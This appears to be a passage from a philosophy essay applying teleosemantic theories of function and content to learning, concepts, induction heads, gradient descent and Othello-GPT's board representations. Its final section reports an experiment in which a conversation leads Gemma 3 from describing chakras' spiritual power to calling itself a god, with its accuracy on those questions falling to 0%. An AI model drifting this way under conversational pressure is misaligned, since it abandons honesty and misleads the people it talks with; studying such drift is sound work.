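Roloff is right about the general notion. The dog's new connection is a new link that gets its content from the regularity that produced it, rather than a rearrangement of parts that already stood for bells being followed by food. But Garson is right that the mapping rule, which Kingsbury's account relies on mainly, only gives contents to new arrangements of old elements. Some new concepts could be built this way, for instance by thinking of a microwave oven as a box that heats food without a flame. Millikan can't take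 this route in general, because she holds that people's conceptions of a thing don't determine what their concept refers to. Someone could have a concept of microwave ovens while believing that they contain a small flame. She therefore needs a mechanism that adds new elements, as well as a rule for combining them.

Even recombination is disputed. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* lists papers by Martínez and Hundertmark among those arguing that standard teleosemantics has trouble explaining how a system can represent new states of affairs. One argument for this is that any set of past successes fits more than one rule. If a bee dances a combination of angle and duration that no bee has danced before, one rule extends the usual pattern to it, while another matches that pattern for every past dance but assigns this one the opposite direction.

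The first rule is simpler, but it is unclear why simplicity should matter to what a dance represents. A better reply is that functions can be described as dispositions for which traits were selected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing Neander and Hundertmark. A disposition covers cases that have never come up. If recruits benefited from a disposition to turn their flight with the angle of the dance, that disposition also determines where they should fly after a dance at an untried angle. Nothing in a bee corresponds to the strange exception in the second rule. Similarly, cells whose response rises steadily with brightness can respond to a light brighter than any their ancestors met. Dispositions can therefore account for new values on an old scale, but not for a concept of a microwave oven.

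### Selection within a lifetime

Garson and Papineau prefer to explain new contents by new selection. Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or retention within a population. Reproduction means that the trait leaves copies, while retention only means that it outlasts its rivals.

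Garson and Papineau describe a rat with two competing synapses that cause feeding, one in response to red things and the other in response to blue things. Only the red things turn out to be food, so the first synapse survives and the second disappears. The surviving synapse gets its function of causing feeding from events in the rat's own life, and need not inherit it from the mechanism that made the synapse.

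A surviving synapse can help its neuron get the nutrients to grow more synapses. The case would fall under the traditional theory if the new synapses counted as copies of the first, but Garson and Papineau think the link is too loose for that. They compare it to a woman who decides to have a second child because her first brings her so much joy. The first child helps to cause the second, but the second isn't a copy of the first.

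A theory that drops the copying requirement may assign functions to too many things. Kingsbury objected in 2008 that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because of their hardness, yet hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks don't form a population in the relevant sense, because how fast one rock erodes makes no difference to the others. Synapses, however, compete, so one can survive at another's expense. They also point out that selection among rocks isn't cumulative, whereas a winning nerve fibre in a zebrafish can grow new branches and compete again. They put less weight on this second reply, since a moth's dark wings can have the function of camouflage without a long accumulation of changes.

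The reply about competition seems adequate for the case of rocks, but it makes the theory harder to apply. Roloff thinks the hardest task is to show that a population with definite boundaries exists at the level where selection is supposed to happen. Anyone who claims that in-context learning creates functions would have to show this too.

The theory also assigns functions too late, because an item gets one this way only after it has itself been selected. A derived function is available as soon as an evolved mechanism has produced the item. People can apparently start thinking about democracy the first time they hear of it, before their concept has been selected over any rival. Garson and Papineau need derived functions anyway for the case of the dog and its bell. Their theory is best understood as an extra source of functions, and both they and Roloff allow that one item might have functions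 of both kinds.

### Drugs that hijack learning

Garson and Papineau concede that the two sources give the same result in familiar cases. Reward learning evolved to produce traits with derived functions, so the rat's synapse has the function of causing feeding on either theory. To show that selection within a lifetime can create functions by itself, Garson and Papineau need a case where the two sources give different results, and they use addictive drugs.

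These drugs set off the dopamine signal of reward learning without any biological reward. Garson and Papineau regard this as a second selection mechanism, a by-product of reward learning, that preserves whatever synapses lead to dopamine. It also operates in ordinary learning, but nobody notices it there because both mechanisms favour the same behaviour. They think it natural to say that the synapses it preserves in a cocaine user have the function of leading the person to seek cocaine. They argue that the synapses can't have inherited this function, because reward learning evolved to strengthen behaviour that had led to real rewards.

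Roloff replies that only the cause of the dopamine's release was unusual. A coffee machine may fail to make coffee because it is broken or because nobody has put any coffee in, and Roloff compares the drug user's learning system to the machine without coffee. The system isn't broken, so there is no reason to deny that its products have derived functions.

If this is right, the synapses presumably inherit the function of leading to a reward, because reward learning has the function of producing synapses that lead to rewards. Synapses that lead to cocaine fail at this function but are very good at the one that Garson and Papineau describe. On a consumer-based theory, this difference would also affect content. If the sight of the drug activates such a synapse, its activity might falsely represent something beneficial on the first view, and truly represent a source of dopamine on Garson and Papineau's.

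Roloff shows that the synapses can have a derived function, but the dispute was about a different function. Whether that matters depends on whether seeking cocaine really is a function of anything in the user's brain. Garson and Papineau say it is, mostly because that is a natural thing to say. It is at least as natural to say that addiction is learning gone wrong, which fits the inherited function better. The example gives us little reason to prefer the generalised theory, but it doesn't refute it either, and Roloff doesn't claim that it does.

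### Which thing did the mechanism meet?

Suppose someone who has never seen a microwave oven walks into a kitchen and finds one. This person has met a particular oven, an instance of a kind, and a white box with a glass door. A mechanism that makes a concept of "whatever was just met" could settle on any of these. The resulting concepts would differ in when they were wrong. Faced with a safe that looks just like the oven, someone with the concept of that appearance would apply it correctly, and someone with the concept of the kind would make a mistake. (A state in a language model raises the same problem, since it might stand for Maren, for the first owner mentioned or for the word "Maren".)

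One answer is that there are several mechanisms with different histories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's 2000 book on concepts suggests that one mechanism may have been selected for recognising individual faces and another for recognising animals by species, each working on its own principles. A new face gives the first mechanism the purpose of recognising that individual, and a new animal gives the second the purpose of recognising its species. The mechanism's evolutionary history then settles whether the new concept is of an individual or a kind. This seems a good answer for faces and animals, but it is hard to believe that evolution supplied a mechanism for kitchen appliances or forms of government.

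Millikan later proposed a consistency test for wholly new things. She uses "unitracker" for a mechanism that re-identifies one thing or kind and is paired with a mental term for it. Garson and Papineau illustrate the test with someone whose unitracker responds to both cotton candy and fibreglass insulation. He eats some cotton candy and judges that this stuff is sweet, then later eats some fibreglass and judges that the same stuff isn't. The contradiction shows that he has been tracking two things as one, so he drops the unitracker, refines it or splits it in two. Unitrackers that keep producing consistent judgements survive.

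The test should catch many concepts that follow mere appearance, because things that look alike often behave differently. It doesn't determine whether a concept refers to an individual oven or to ovens in general, because someone tracking a single oven can consistently judge that its door sticks, and someone tracking the kind can consistently judge that ovens heat soup. To distinguish the two, the mechanism needs some prior expectation about which properties carry over from one encounter to the next. The test also takes time, so it is unclear what the concept refers to before any contradiction could have shown up.

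How a concept is used may help settle its content. Kingsbury argues that the desire for something sweet is a desire for sweetness, although in the past it led people to both sweet tastes and sugar, and the sugar is what helped them survive. The mechanisms that use the desire as a representation combine it with beliefs about what is sweet and where to find it. The digestive system benefits from the sugar but doesn't use the desire as a representation. Sugarless candy therefore satisfies the desire. By the same reasoning, if someone uses what they learned from one microwave oven to operate others, their concept is probably of that kind of oven.

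This reasoning can be circular, because it describes the use in terms of beliefs that already have contents. Kingsbury considers a version of this objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and replies that the function of a desire is to bring about a certain state of affairs, and we mention the desire's content only because that is the easiest way to identify the state. This reply is reasonable when past successes favour one state of affairs over similar ones. A new concept may not have any successes yet, so we have to rely on what made earlier products of the same mechanism useful.

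Martínez would look for whatever explains why the useful and the detectable properties occur together. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and this feeds it because such things are usually flies where it lives. Martínez takes the frog's state to represent the natural kind that explains why things with those visible features are usually food. He applies the idea to the kimu, creatures that Paul Pietroski invented in 1992. A mutation makes some kimu seek out red things, so they climb a hill each dawn to see the sunrise and avoid predators in the valley as a result. Pietroski thinks their state represents red. Millikan suggests that it represents fewer predators in this direction, and Martínez suggests the top of the hill, because the hill explains why red and safety go together.

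For the microwave oven, Martínez's approach would favour the kind, since ovens that look alike also heat food because manufacturers copy a design. The approach suits an open-ended mechanism because the mechanism needn't contain a list of kinds in advance. But it may not rule out the individual, since there are also reasons why one particular oven keeps its scratches and its sticking door. The best answer available is that the relation is as specific as the explanation of the mechanism's past success. If the mechanism helped our ancestors by making concepts of kinds, it should make a concept of the kind now. If concepts of individuals helped just as often, and nothing in the mechanism treats the two differently, there may be no fact about which it should have made.

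Democracy is a harder case than microwave ovens because someone who hears about it on the radio has encountered only a word, whereas they can encounter an oven directly. The adaptor is presumably whatever the speaker was talking about, so the relation to it depends on what the speaker's words mean.

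## Induction heads: how training can give a circuit a context-dependent function

An item can only inherit a function from a producer that already has one. The bee's dance mechanism got its function from natural selection, but a language model has no evolutionary ancestors, so any function a mechanism inside the model has must come from training or from the people who ran it. The induction circuit, a small mechanism that continues patterns from earlier in a text, is a good test case because researchers know how it works and have watched it form.

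### Two heads and a short text

Suppose a model reads "Maren Tolvick met Joss. Maren", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. The name is invented, but the model will probably expect "Tolvick" next. An induction circuit produces this result with two attention heads:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies information about the token there. At "Tolvick" it adds a vector to the residual stream that marks this position as coming right after "Maren".
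2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "Maren" computes a query from the current token and compares it with keys computed from these marks. The best match is at "Tolvick", so the head copies information about that token and raises its logit.

The second step needs the marks from the first, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to carry out both. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that one-layer models never formed induction heads and learned little from context. They altered these models so that the key at each position could include part of the previous position's key, which does the first head's job. The altered models did learn from context.

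The circuit can't identify the orrery's owner, because the word after "orrery" in the original prompt was "in" and copying would only reproduce that word. But the mark at "Tolvick" is already a simple in-context representation.

### How the circuit forms

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured learning from context by how much lower a model's loss (its prediction error) was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4 nats, so the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same part of training.

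This timing could also be explained by a more general change, since the models may have learned at that point to combine layers, which would have made both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. The evidence from small models is better. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all the learning from context disappeared. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal model fully characterised by 19 quantities. Three of them grew large during training, and these three together make up an induction head. Training only those three produced the head just as well and slightly sooner.

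For a theory of function, it matters most whether the circuit exists because copying helped. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) tested something close to this by changing the training text. No induction heads formed when a model saw at most 16 tokens at a time, which left few repetitions to exploit. None formed either when only 30% of the chunks of text contained a repeated pair of tokens, even with chunk length unchanged. Formation also depended on how often pairs recurred and how reliably the second token followed the first. Model size made no significant difference to when the heads appeared. This is strong evidence that the circuit forms because copying lowers the loss, and not just because transformers tend to develop such heads.

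### What happens when researchers remove it

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Later work counts against this, at least where in-context learning means learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, they disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that weren't also strong function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

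The two groups measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in all but the smaller models, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in three models that each apply 36 layers. It therefore seems wrong to say that the function of an induction head is in-context learning, since its function, if it has one, is narrower.

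Removing a head also tests only what it contributes now, whereas a historical function depends on what it contributed while it was forming. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model on sequences of images and labels, and several heads in the second layer became induction heads. Disabling the strongest one lowered accuracy by 1%, and disabling any other made almost no difference. Yet the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy with all the others disabled, and the others together could do the same without it. A head can therefore have a function even if removing it changes little, just as both kidneys have the function of filtering blood even though a person can live with one.

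A head's contribution can also change during training. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, and none changed in the other direction. This leaves open whether the earlier or later contribution determines a head's function. The same question applies to a penguin's wing, since its ancestors used their wings to fly and penguins use theirs to swim. If recent selection determines the wing's function, the later part of training should determine the head's. Yin and Steinhardt also consider that such heads may do both jobs.

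### A function that covers any token

An induction circuit is naturally described in relational terms, because it raises the probability of whatever token followed the current one earlier in the text. In the notation used for the chameleon, y is the token that followed last time, x is the circuit's output, and R(x, y) holds when x favours y. At the second "Maren", the adaptor is "Tolvick", and the circuit's adapted function is to make "Tolvick" more probable.

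This description would be wrong if the model had separately learned what to do with each pair of tokens, like the adding machine with a stored table. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a complete table would need about 2.5 billion entries. Size alone doesn't rule out a partial table, but the standard test for induction heads uses random sequences, in which almost every pair is unfamiliar. Singh and colleagues also kept a fifth of all pairs of labels out of training, and their model handled those pairs well. Unfamiliar pairs can be handled because the induction head compares a query with a key in the same way for every token, so the explanation of its past successes also covers Maren Tolvick.

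Olsson and colleagues found that some of these heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical. Millikan requires us to describe functions as generally as the explanation allows, so the relation may be broader still, something like "whatever followed a token like this one".

An error that Olsson and colleagues noticed helps to separate two functions of induction heads, copying and prediction. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". Models predicted "Potter" worse after induction heads had formed than before, because they now predicted "Dursley" again. In one sense the circuit worked correctly, since it copied what had followed "Mrs". But copying is useful only as a means of predicting the text, and here the prediction was wrong. Similarly, a bee can dance correctly for flowers that a farmer then mows before the recruits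 arrive. The Normal condition for the circuit's success is that pairs in a text tend to recur, and Aoyama and colleagues weakened this condition when they made repetitions rare or unreliable.

Other heads can make such errors less likely. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sequences in which a hidden context determines which token follows which. Some heads match the current context with earlier ones. When the experimenters disabled these heads, the model's predictions got worse, and its induction heads became worse at learning where to attend. The producer of a given output may therefore be much larger than two heads.

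### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Training adjusts each weight w by a small step that depends on how the loss L changes with it:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The step raises the weight if doing so would lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this resembles natural selection closely enough for teleosemantics to apply, because training tends to retain weights that reduce error, much as evolution retains traits that help their bearers. They grant that biological mutations are random and these adjustments aren't, but think the difference doesn't matter. That seems right, since hearts would still be for pumping blood even if useful mutations were more likely than harmful ones.

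Two other differences are more serious. First, Millikan requires actual rivals, but a training run usually has only one set of weights, and the slightly different weights that the derivative compares it with never exist. Second, the derivative describes the effect of a change that hasn't been made yet. Direct functions require past success, and it is unclear how a step based on this derivative could reward anything for that.

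A simplified model of the circuit helps with past success. Let p be how strongly the first head marks each position, m how strongly the second head matches those marks, and c how strongly it copies what it finds. Suppose the boost to the right token is s = p × m × c. Then:

∂L/∂p = (dL/ds) × m × c

If all three strengths are 0.1, a small increase in p adds only 0.01 times that increase to the boost. Once they have all reached 0.5, the same increase adds 25 times as much. (This is one reason such circuits can form suddenly. Singh and colleagues traced the jump to three parts of the circuit that each develop smoothly.) Training therefore strengthens the marking only to the extent that later parts already use the marks. Those parts came to use the marks because earlier, weaker versions of the first head were already making them. So the first head is as strong as it is partly because its earlier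 versions made marks that helped to predict text, which comes close to meeting Millikan's first condition.

Millikan introduced rivals to exclude mere repeating cycles. Gradient descent also excludes these, since the updates would have been different if the marks hadn't lowered the loss. Sometimes there are actual rivals too. Kapl and colleagues trained models on eight labelled images followed by a ninth image to label. As long as each class kept its label throughout training, a model could either copy the label from the context or memorise it in the weights. The ability to use the context rose early, then declined as memorisation improved. When the labels changed with every sequence, memorising them was useless, and every type of model the researchers tested became nearly perfect at using the context.

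It is harder to say whether the heads within one model compete, as Garson's theory of functions would require. Once one head has removed most of the loss, little is left to strengthen the others, and Singh and colleagues compare the heads to runners in a race. But they also found that one of the slower heads to learn alone came second when all the heads trained together, perhaps because the strongest head helped it. A strict reader of Millikan could still object that a single training run involves no selection. But the circuit's effect during training explains why the circuit is there, and the theory needed selection only to provide that kind of explanation.

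Coelho Mollo and Millière's account doesn't require rivals. They draw on Nicholas Shea's work and argue that training, as a form of learning, stabilises the roles of a model's internal states. On this view, the induction circuit has a function because feedback kept it in place for copying. This fits gradient descent better than a theory built around reproduction does, but stability alone can't be enough to give a circuit a function, because a useless head may also be stable if nothing pushes it to change. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, write that a model learns only distinctions that improve its predictions. That is a good description of what training favours, but random starting weights and the side effects of useful updates can also leave features that don't help prediction. Both the stabilisation view and the retention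 view therefore rest on the same evidence that the circuit wouldn't have formed or lasted if it hadn't lowered the loss.

### Functions from the designers

On Millikan's account, a pen gets its function from what its maker intended. The mark at "Tolvick" could similarly get its function, through several steps, from what the model's developers intended. The developers want a model that predicts text, so they build an optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. Its function is relational, because it should produce weights that suit whatever text the developers supply. This training text is the optimiser's adaptor. Pairs of tokens often recur in the text, so suitable weights will include a circuit that copies. The training text thus gives the circuit a general function, which is also relational, with the prompt as the adaptor that determines what the circuit should do in a particular case.

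But nobody designed induction heads; researchers found them in existing models. In the title of a 2024 paper, Hurshman asks, *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* Opacity seems most damaging to the claim that they do if functions come from designers, because designers can't intend a particular effect of a part they don't know about. But a chain of derived functions may not need such specific intentions, just as the key-copying machine didn't.

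A worse problem is that the chain gives every part of the model the same function. The induction circuit inherits the function of helping to predict text, but so does a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Kingsbury's belief about play-dough raised the same difficulty. To say what the induction circuit in particular is for, we have to look at how it lowered the loss during training, and the designers' intentions then contribute little to the explanation.

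The developers' wishes can also conflict with the training history. Suppose a model memorises a private phone number that appeared many times in its training text. Producing the number lowered the loss, so the weights responsible have that function if functions depend on what training retained. The developers presumably never wanted this, although they did build the optimiser to lower the loss on all of the text. The idea of a derived function gives no rule for choosing between the training history and the developers' wishes.

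### Functions from copying

Millikan's first condition, which mentions copies, seems to apply literally to model weights. A company puts the same file on thousands of machines because earlier instances of those weights performed well. But this selects whole files, so useless heads are copied as faithfully as induction heads. Genes also spread by accompanying useful neighbours, but recombination tends to separate them over many generations, and nothing comparable happens to the parts of a file. The copying also happens only after the circuit has formed. If it were the only source of function, a circuit would have no function in a research model that nobody copied, even though it worked in exactly the same way.

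Copying can also happen during training. Kapl and colleagues examined a model that grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating its central layers, after which the copies trained separately. The final model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original layers. Ten of the twelve came from the two that were already strong before the first duplication. One of those two wasn't among the final twelve, but three of its copies were.

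This resembles a biological lineage, with descent, variation and unequal success, except that the heads weren't copied because of what they did. The procedure duplicated the central layers on a schedule, including every weak head in them. A comparison model that never duplicated a layer also developed induction heads, so copying doesn't explain why such heads exist. In both models, gradient descent produced the difference between useful and useless heads.

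### From the circuit to the mark

The four accounts have different consequences for the mark that forms at "Tolvick".

| Source of the circuit's function | When the circuit has it | What the mark at "Tolvick" gets |
|---|---|---|
| Retention of weights that lowered the loss | Gradually, as the parts come to depend on each other | The function of making the induction head attend here when "Maren" recurs |
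| Stabilisation by learning | Once feedback has begun to hold the circuit in place | The same function |
| Designers' intentions | As soon as the optimiser produces the circuit | The function of helping to predict the text, and anything more specific only from the history of training |
| Copying into deployed instances | Only in the copies | The same function as under retention, but none in the original |

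The first two accounts are the most plausible, and on either, Roloff's definition of inheritance applies easily. The previous-token head has the function of making marks that correspond to preceding tokens, and by making them it performs the further function of guiding the induction head. The mark at "Tolvick" inherits this further function, with "Maren" as the preceding token. The mark may not need to inherit the function, since marks as a kind, like bee dances, also have a relational function.

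The mark also seems to have content. The induction head is its consumer, and the head's past successes depended on the rule that a mark for token A at a given position corresponds to A being the token just before that position. So the mark represents that the preceding token was "Maren". This is a fact about a word in a text, and the circuit could serve its purpose equally well whether "Maren" named a person, named a boat or was a misprint.

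A mark can also be wrong. Suppose an experimenter replaces the mark at "Tolvick" with the one that a token following "Joss" would normally have. When "Joss" next appears, the induction head will attend to "Tolvick" and make it more probable. By the same rule, the new mark falsely represents "Joss" as having come before "Tolvick". It is less clear that the mark still has a derived function, since the previous-token head didn't make it. As with the bee that has a spasm on the comb, the answer depends on how much something other than a state's normal producer can contribute to it before it loses that function. If the previous-token head had instead produced the mark by attending one position too far back, this would be a clear case of misrepresentation.

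## Othello boards and false stories: what the text says and what it is about

The mark at "Tolvick" only concerns which word came before which. Some models also form states that seem to be about something their text never describes. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied case, Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

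### A board the text never shows

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Each of the model's 60 tokens names a square where a player can put a disc. In this notation the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the disc on D5 turns black, and White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. The text so far is just "C5". D5 can't appear in it, because the four central squares have no tokens.

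Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million random legal games. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The model can't just have memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they left every game that opened at C5, a quarter of the game tree, out of the training data.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that was a small neural network got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, but linear probes always got at least 20% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes did badly because the model records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear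 probe for this was right 99.6% of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until we compare it with how well simple facts about the input predict the same thing. Nanda and colleagues got only 61.8% of squares right by guessing the most likely state of each square at each point in the game, though a stricter comparison would also use which squares each player had played on.

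To find out whether the model uses the record, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. For example, if they made D5 white again after Black's opening, White's legal replies would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No real game can reach this board, because Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits on reachable positions and 1,000 on unreachable ones. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler method, adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer (0.10 errors, against 2.72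 without the edit). They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors.

The unreachable boards are the most interesting for a theory of function because the model responded to them as the rules require, even though training can't have favoured any particular response to them.

### Where the record breaks down

Later work mostly supports the finding but limits it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) objects that probes can't measure how meaningful the overall layout of the recorded board is, but reports more direct evidence for such a record after testing seven types of model. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of a game, the model often computes the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict moves. Edits to the recorded board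 still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the model may use several methods at once.

The results for chess are less favourable. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models, and those with the largest training sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary games. They matched each model against opponents that made only legal moves but chose them to provoke illegal replies. Every model made illegal moves, and most did so in nearly every game against the strongest opponent. One opponent chose moves to confuse the board probe. When it provoked an illegal move from the models with the largest training sets, the board that the probe decoded usually ruled that move out, and would have allowed it in only 2% to 19% of cases.

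The chess result is good evidence that the decoded board is largely inert in the last layer, which Balogh and Jelasity probed, but weaker evidence that chess models never use a board record. Only the output step follows that layer. In Othello-GPT, the best results came from editing the middle layers and every layer after them. A record that earlier layers have already used may still be readable in the last layer, even if it no longer affects the computation.

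### Filling in the schema

Most of the six entries are easy to fill in for Othello-GPT. The required relation is that a direction for each square should correspond to whether the square holds the current player's disc, the opponent's disc or no disc. Training fixed this mapping rule. The adaptor is the position after the moves in the prompt. A position that did not occur in training is a new value under the same rule, as when a beaver slaps the water at a new spot. The range covers at least the positions that legal play can reach. The consumer is whatever turns the board representation into predictions, and the further effect is to make legal moves more probable.

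The producer is harder to identify. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research as a two-step procedure in which the model updates the board and then uses it to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found some of the parts that carry out the first step. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have already used, and some heads attend only to one player's moves. But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the record to scratch paper that several layers gradually fill in while also using it. One layer may therefore be the producer for one square and the consumer for another. Millikan's account can allow this, since the two roles don't need separate places, but it means that the producer can't be found by drawing a line between two layers.

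Whether training selected the model to record every square is less clear. Many squares make no difference to the next legal move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divided the training signal behind each square's record into three parts:

1. The direct part comes from predicting the very next move.
2. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, which can look back at this position through attention.
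3. The shared part comes from the rest of the game, because the same weights do the work at every position.

For squares that didn't matter to the next move, the direct part was indistinguishable from zero. The other two parts were positive, so the model still recorded these squares, though less accurately.

The pre-cached part fits Millikan's account well, since the record persisted because it helped with later moves. The shared part fits less easily, because weights that record F6 at move 20, when it matters, will also record it at move 12, when nothing depends on it. It seems better to say that both records have the same function, because the same mechanism produces them in the same way, although someone could call the earlier one a by-product. Similarly, a bee's dance is still about nectar even if no other bee follows it. The lower accuracy suggests that the mechanism does some of its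 tasks better than others, so it would be a mistake to treat the content for every square as equally precise.

What the consumers need also depends on the training text. When Li and colleagues trained a second model on championship games, its predictions depended on many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal, presumably because experts choose moves strategically.

### The move list or the board?

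So far the adaptor has been "the position", which could mean either an arrangement of discs on a board or a fact about the list of moves, namely that the list leaves D5 black under the rules. In the random games, a program generated legal moves and no one put a disc on a board. The two descriptions are true in exactly the same cases, so no past success can favour one over the other.

Millikan's preference for the most proximate Normal explanation seems to favour the list. For a heart, that explanation leaves out where the electrical impulses usually come from. Similarly, we can explain the model's past successes by the fact that its record matched the position implied by the list and the next token was one the rules allow in that position. A less proximate explanation would cover why the tokens obey the rules.

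Coelho Mollo and Millière resist this conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of function. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately, and whether it succeeds at these can depend on the world. They argue that pre-training, the first stage, in which a model only predicts text, can give its internal states such functions. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions, and training therefore favours states that track the situation. Othello-GPT is their main example. They expect this only in limited domains, because most text lacks the fixed pieces and strict rules of games.

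The efficiency argument explains well why the model records the board at all. But in pre-training the model tracks the board as a means of predicting moves, whereas the word "ultimate" suggests that prediction serves the purpose of tracking the board. Tracking the board can still be a function, just as contracting is a function of the heart even though it contracts in order to pump blood. However, training favours only as much tracking of the world as prediction requires, which may be less than the whole board.

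Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give some evidence that Othello models rely on less than the full board. They trained existing models a little further on small artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the true state of the game. For instance, they might assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random. A model that relied on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. The Othello models instead generalised as if they relied on the set of legal next moves, which very different boards can share.

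This supports the objection that prediction needs only facts about text, but it isn't decisive. A model learning a new task may draw on whatever is easiest to reuse, and the editing experiments show that individual squares matter to the original task. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) seems about right to conclude that the model has acquired a board record with a demonstrated role in prediction, and that calling this record a world model doesn't show that the model understands the world.

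If two people play a game of Othello and whoever writes it down gets one move wrong, the list of moves no longer matches the board. The players carry on from the real position, so the later moves fit the board better than they fit the list. If a training set contained many games like this, a model could improve its predictions by working out the real position, and training would favour mechanisms that did so. A representation in the model that followed the misprint would then be wrong. In a novel, by contrast, if the first chapter says London has no river, later chapters will probably agree, so the first chapter will predict them better than facts about the real London.

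This suggests a test for whether a function that comes from pre-training concerns the world or the story told in the earlier text. It concerns whichever better predicts later text. Where the two always agree, as in the random Othello games, the training history doesn't determine which one the function concerns.

### Training on preferred answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case is stronger for post-training, in which developers adjust a model after it has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, partly for factual accuracy. The developers then change the weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Internal states that help the model answer accurately survive this training because of how they relate to the facts, so tracking the facts is part of their function. They can have this function even if the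 model makes many mistakes, as long as its answers are judged against the facts.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to determine whether these models have content, when it isn't what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since quite simple animals have states with content. This reply seems right, because the theory doesn't specify how much selection has to affect performance. Grindrod prefers to apply Millikan's theory of language, on which a model's words can be meaningful because they belong to a language that people already use. That may explain why the model's output "Maren" is a name, but it doesn't explain what the state that produced it represents.

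A more serious problem with the argument from post-training is that the judges can only reward what they take to be true. If most of them share a mistake, training favours a state that tracks their opinions over one that tracks the facts. The argument works fairly well if the judges looked things up carefully, because the facts then explain their choices, but badly if they went by what sounded right. The judges also reward helpfulness, and a helpful model will play a character when a user asks it to, so post-training doesn't favour true statements in every context.

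### A conversation about chakras

In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 3, the text did not match the world. The reversal after the conversation about consciousness is hard to call an error, because people disagree about the true answers. The second conversation is more useful here, as a model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras (supposed centres of energy in the body) and ends by describing itself as a god.

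For each set of questions they calculated a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

Here φ(q, a) measures how far towards the "factual" side Gemma's state lies after it reads question q with answer a. The margin is positive if the true answers lie further towards that side. For the chakra questions, the margin was positive before the conversation and negative by the end. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers to these questions also fell, from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

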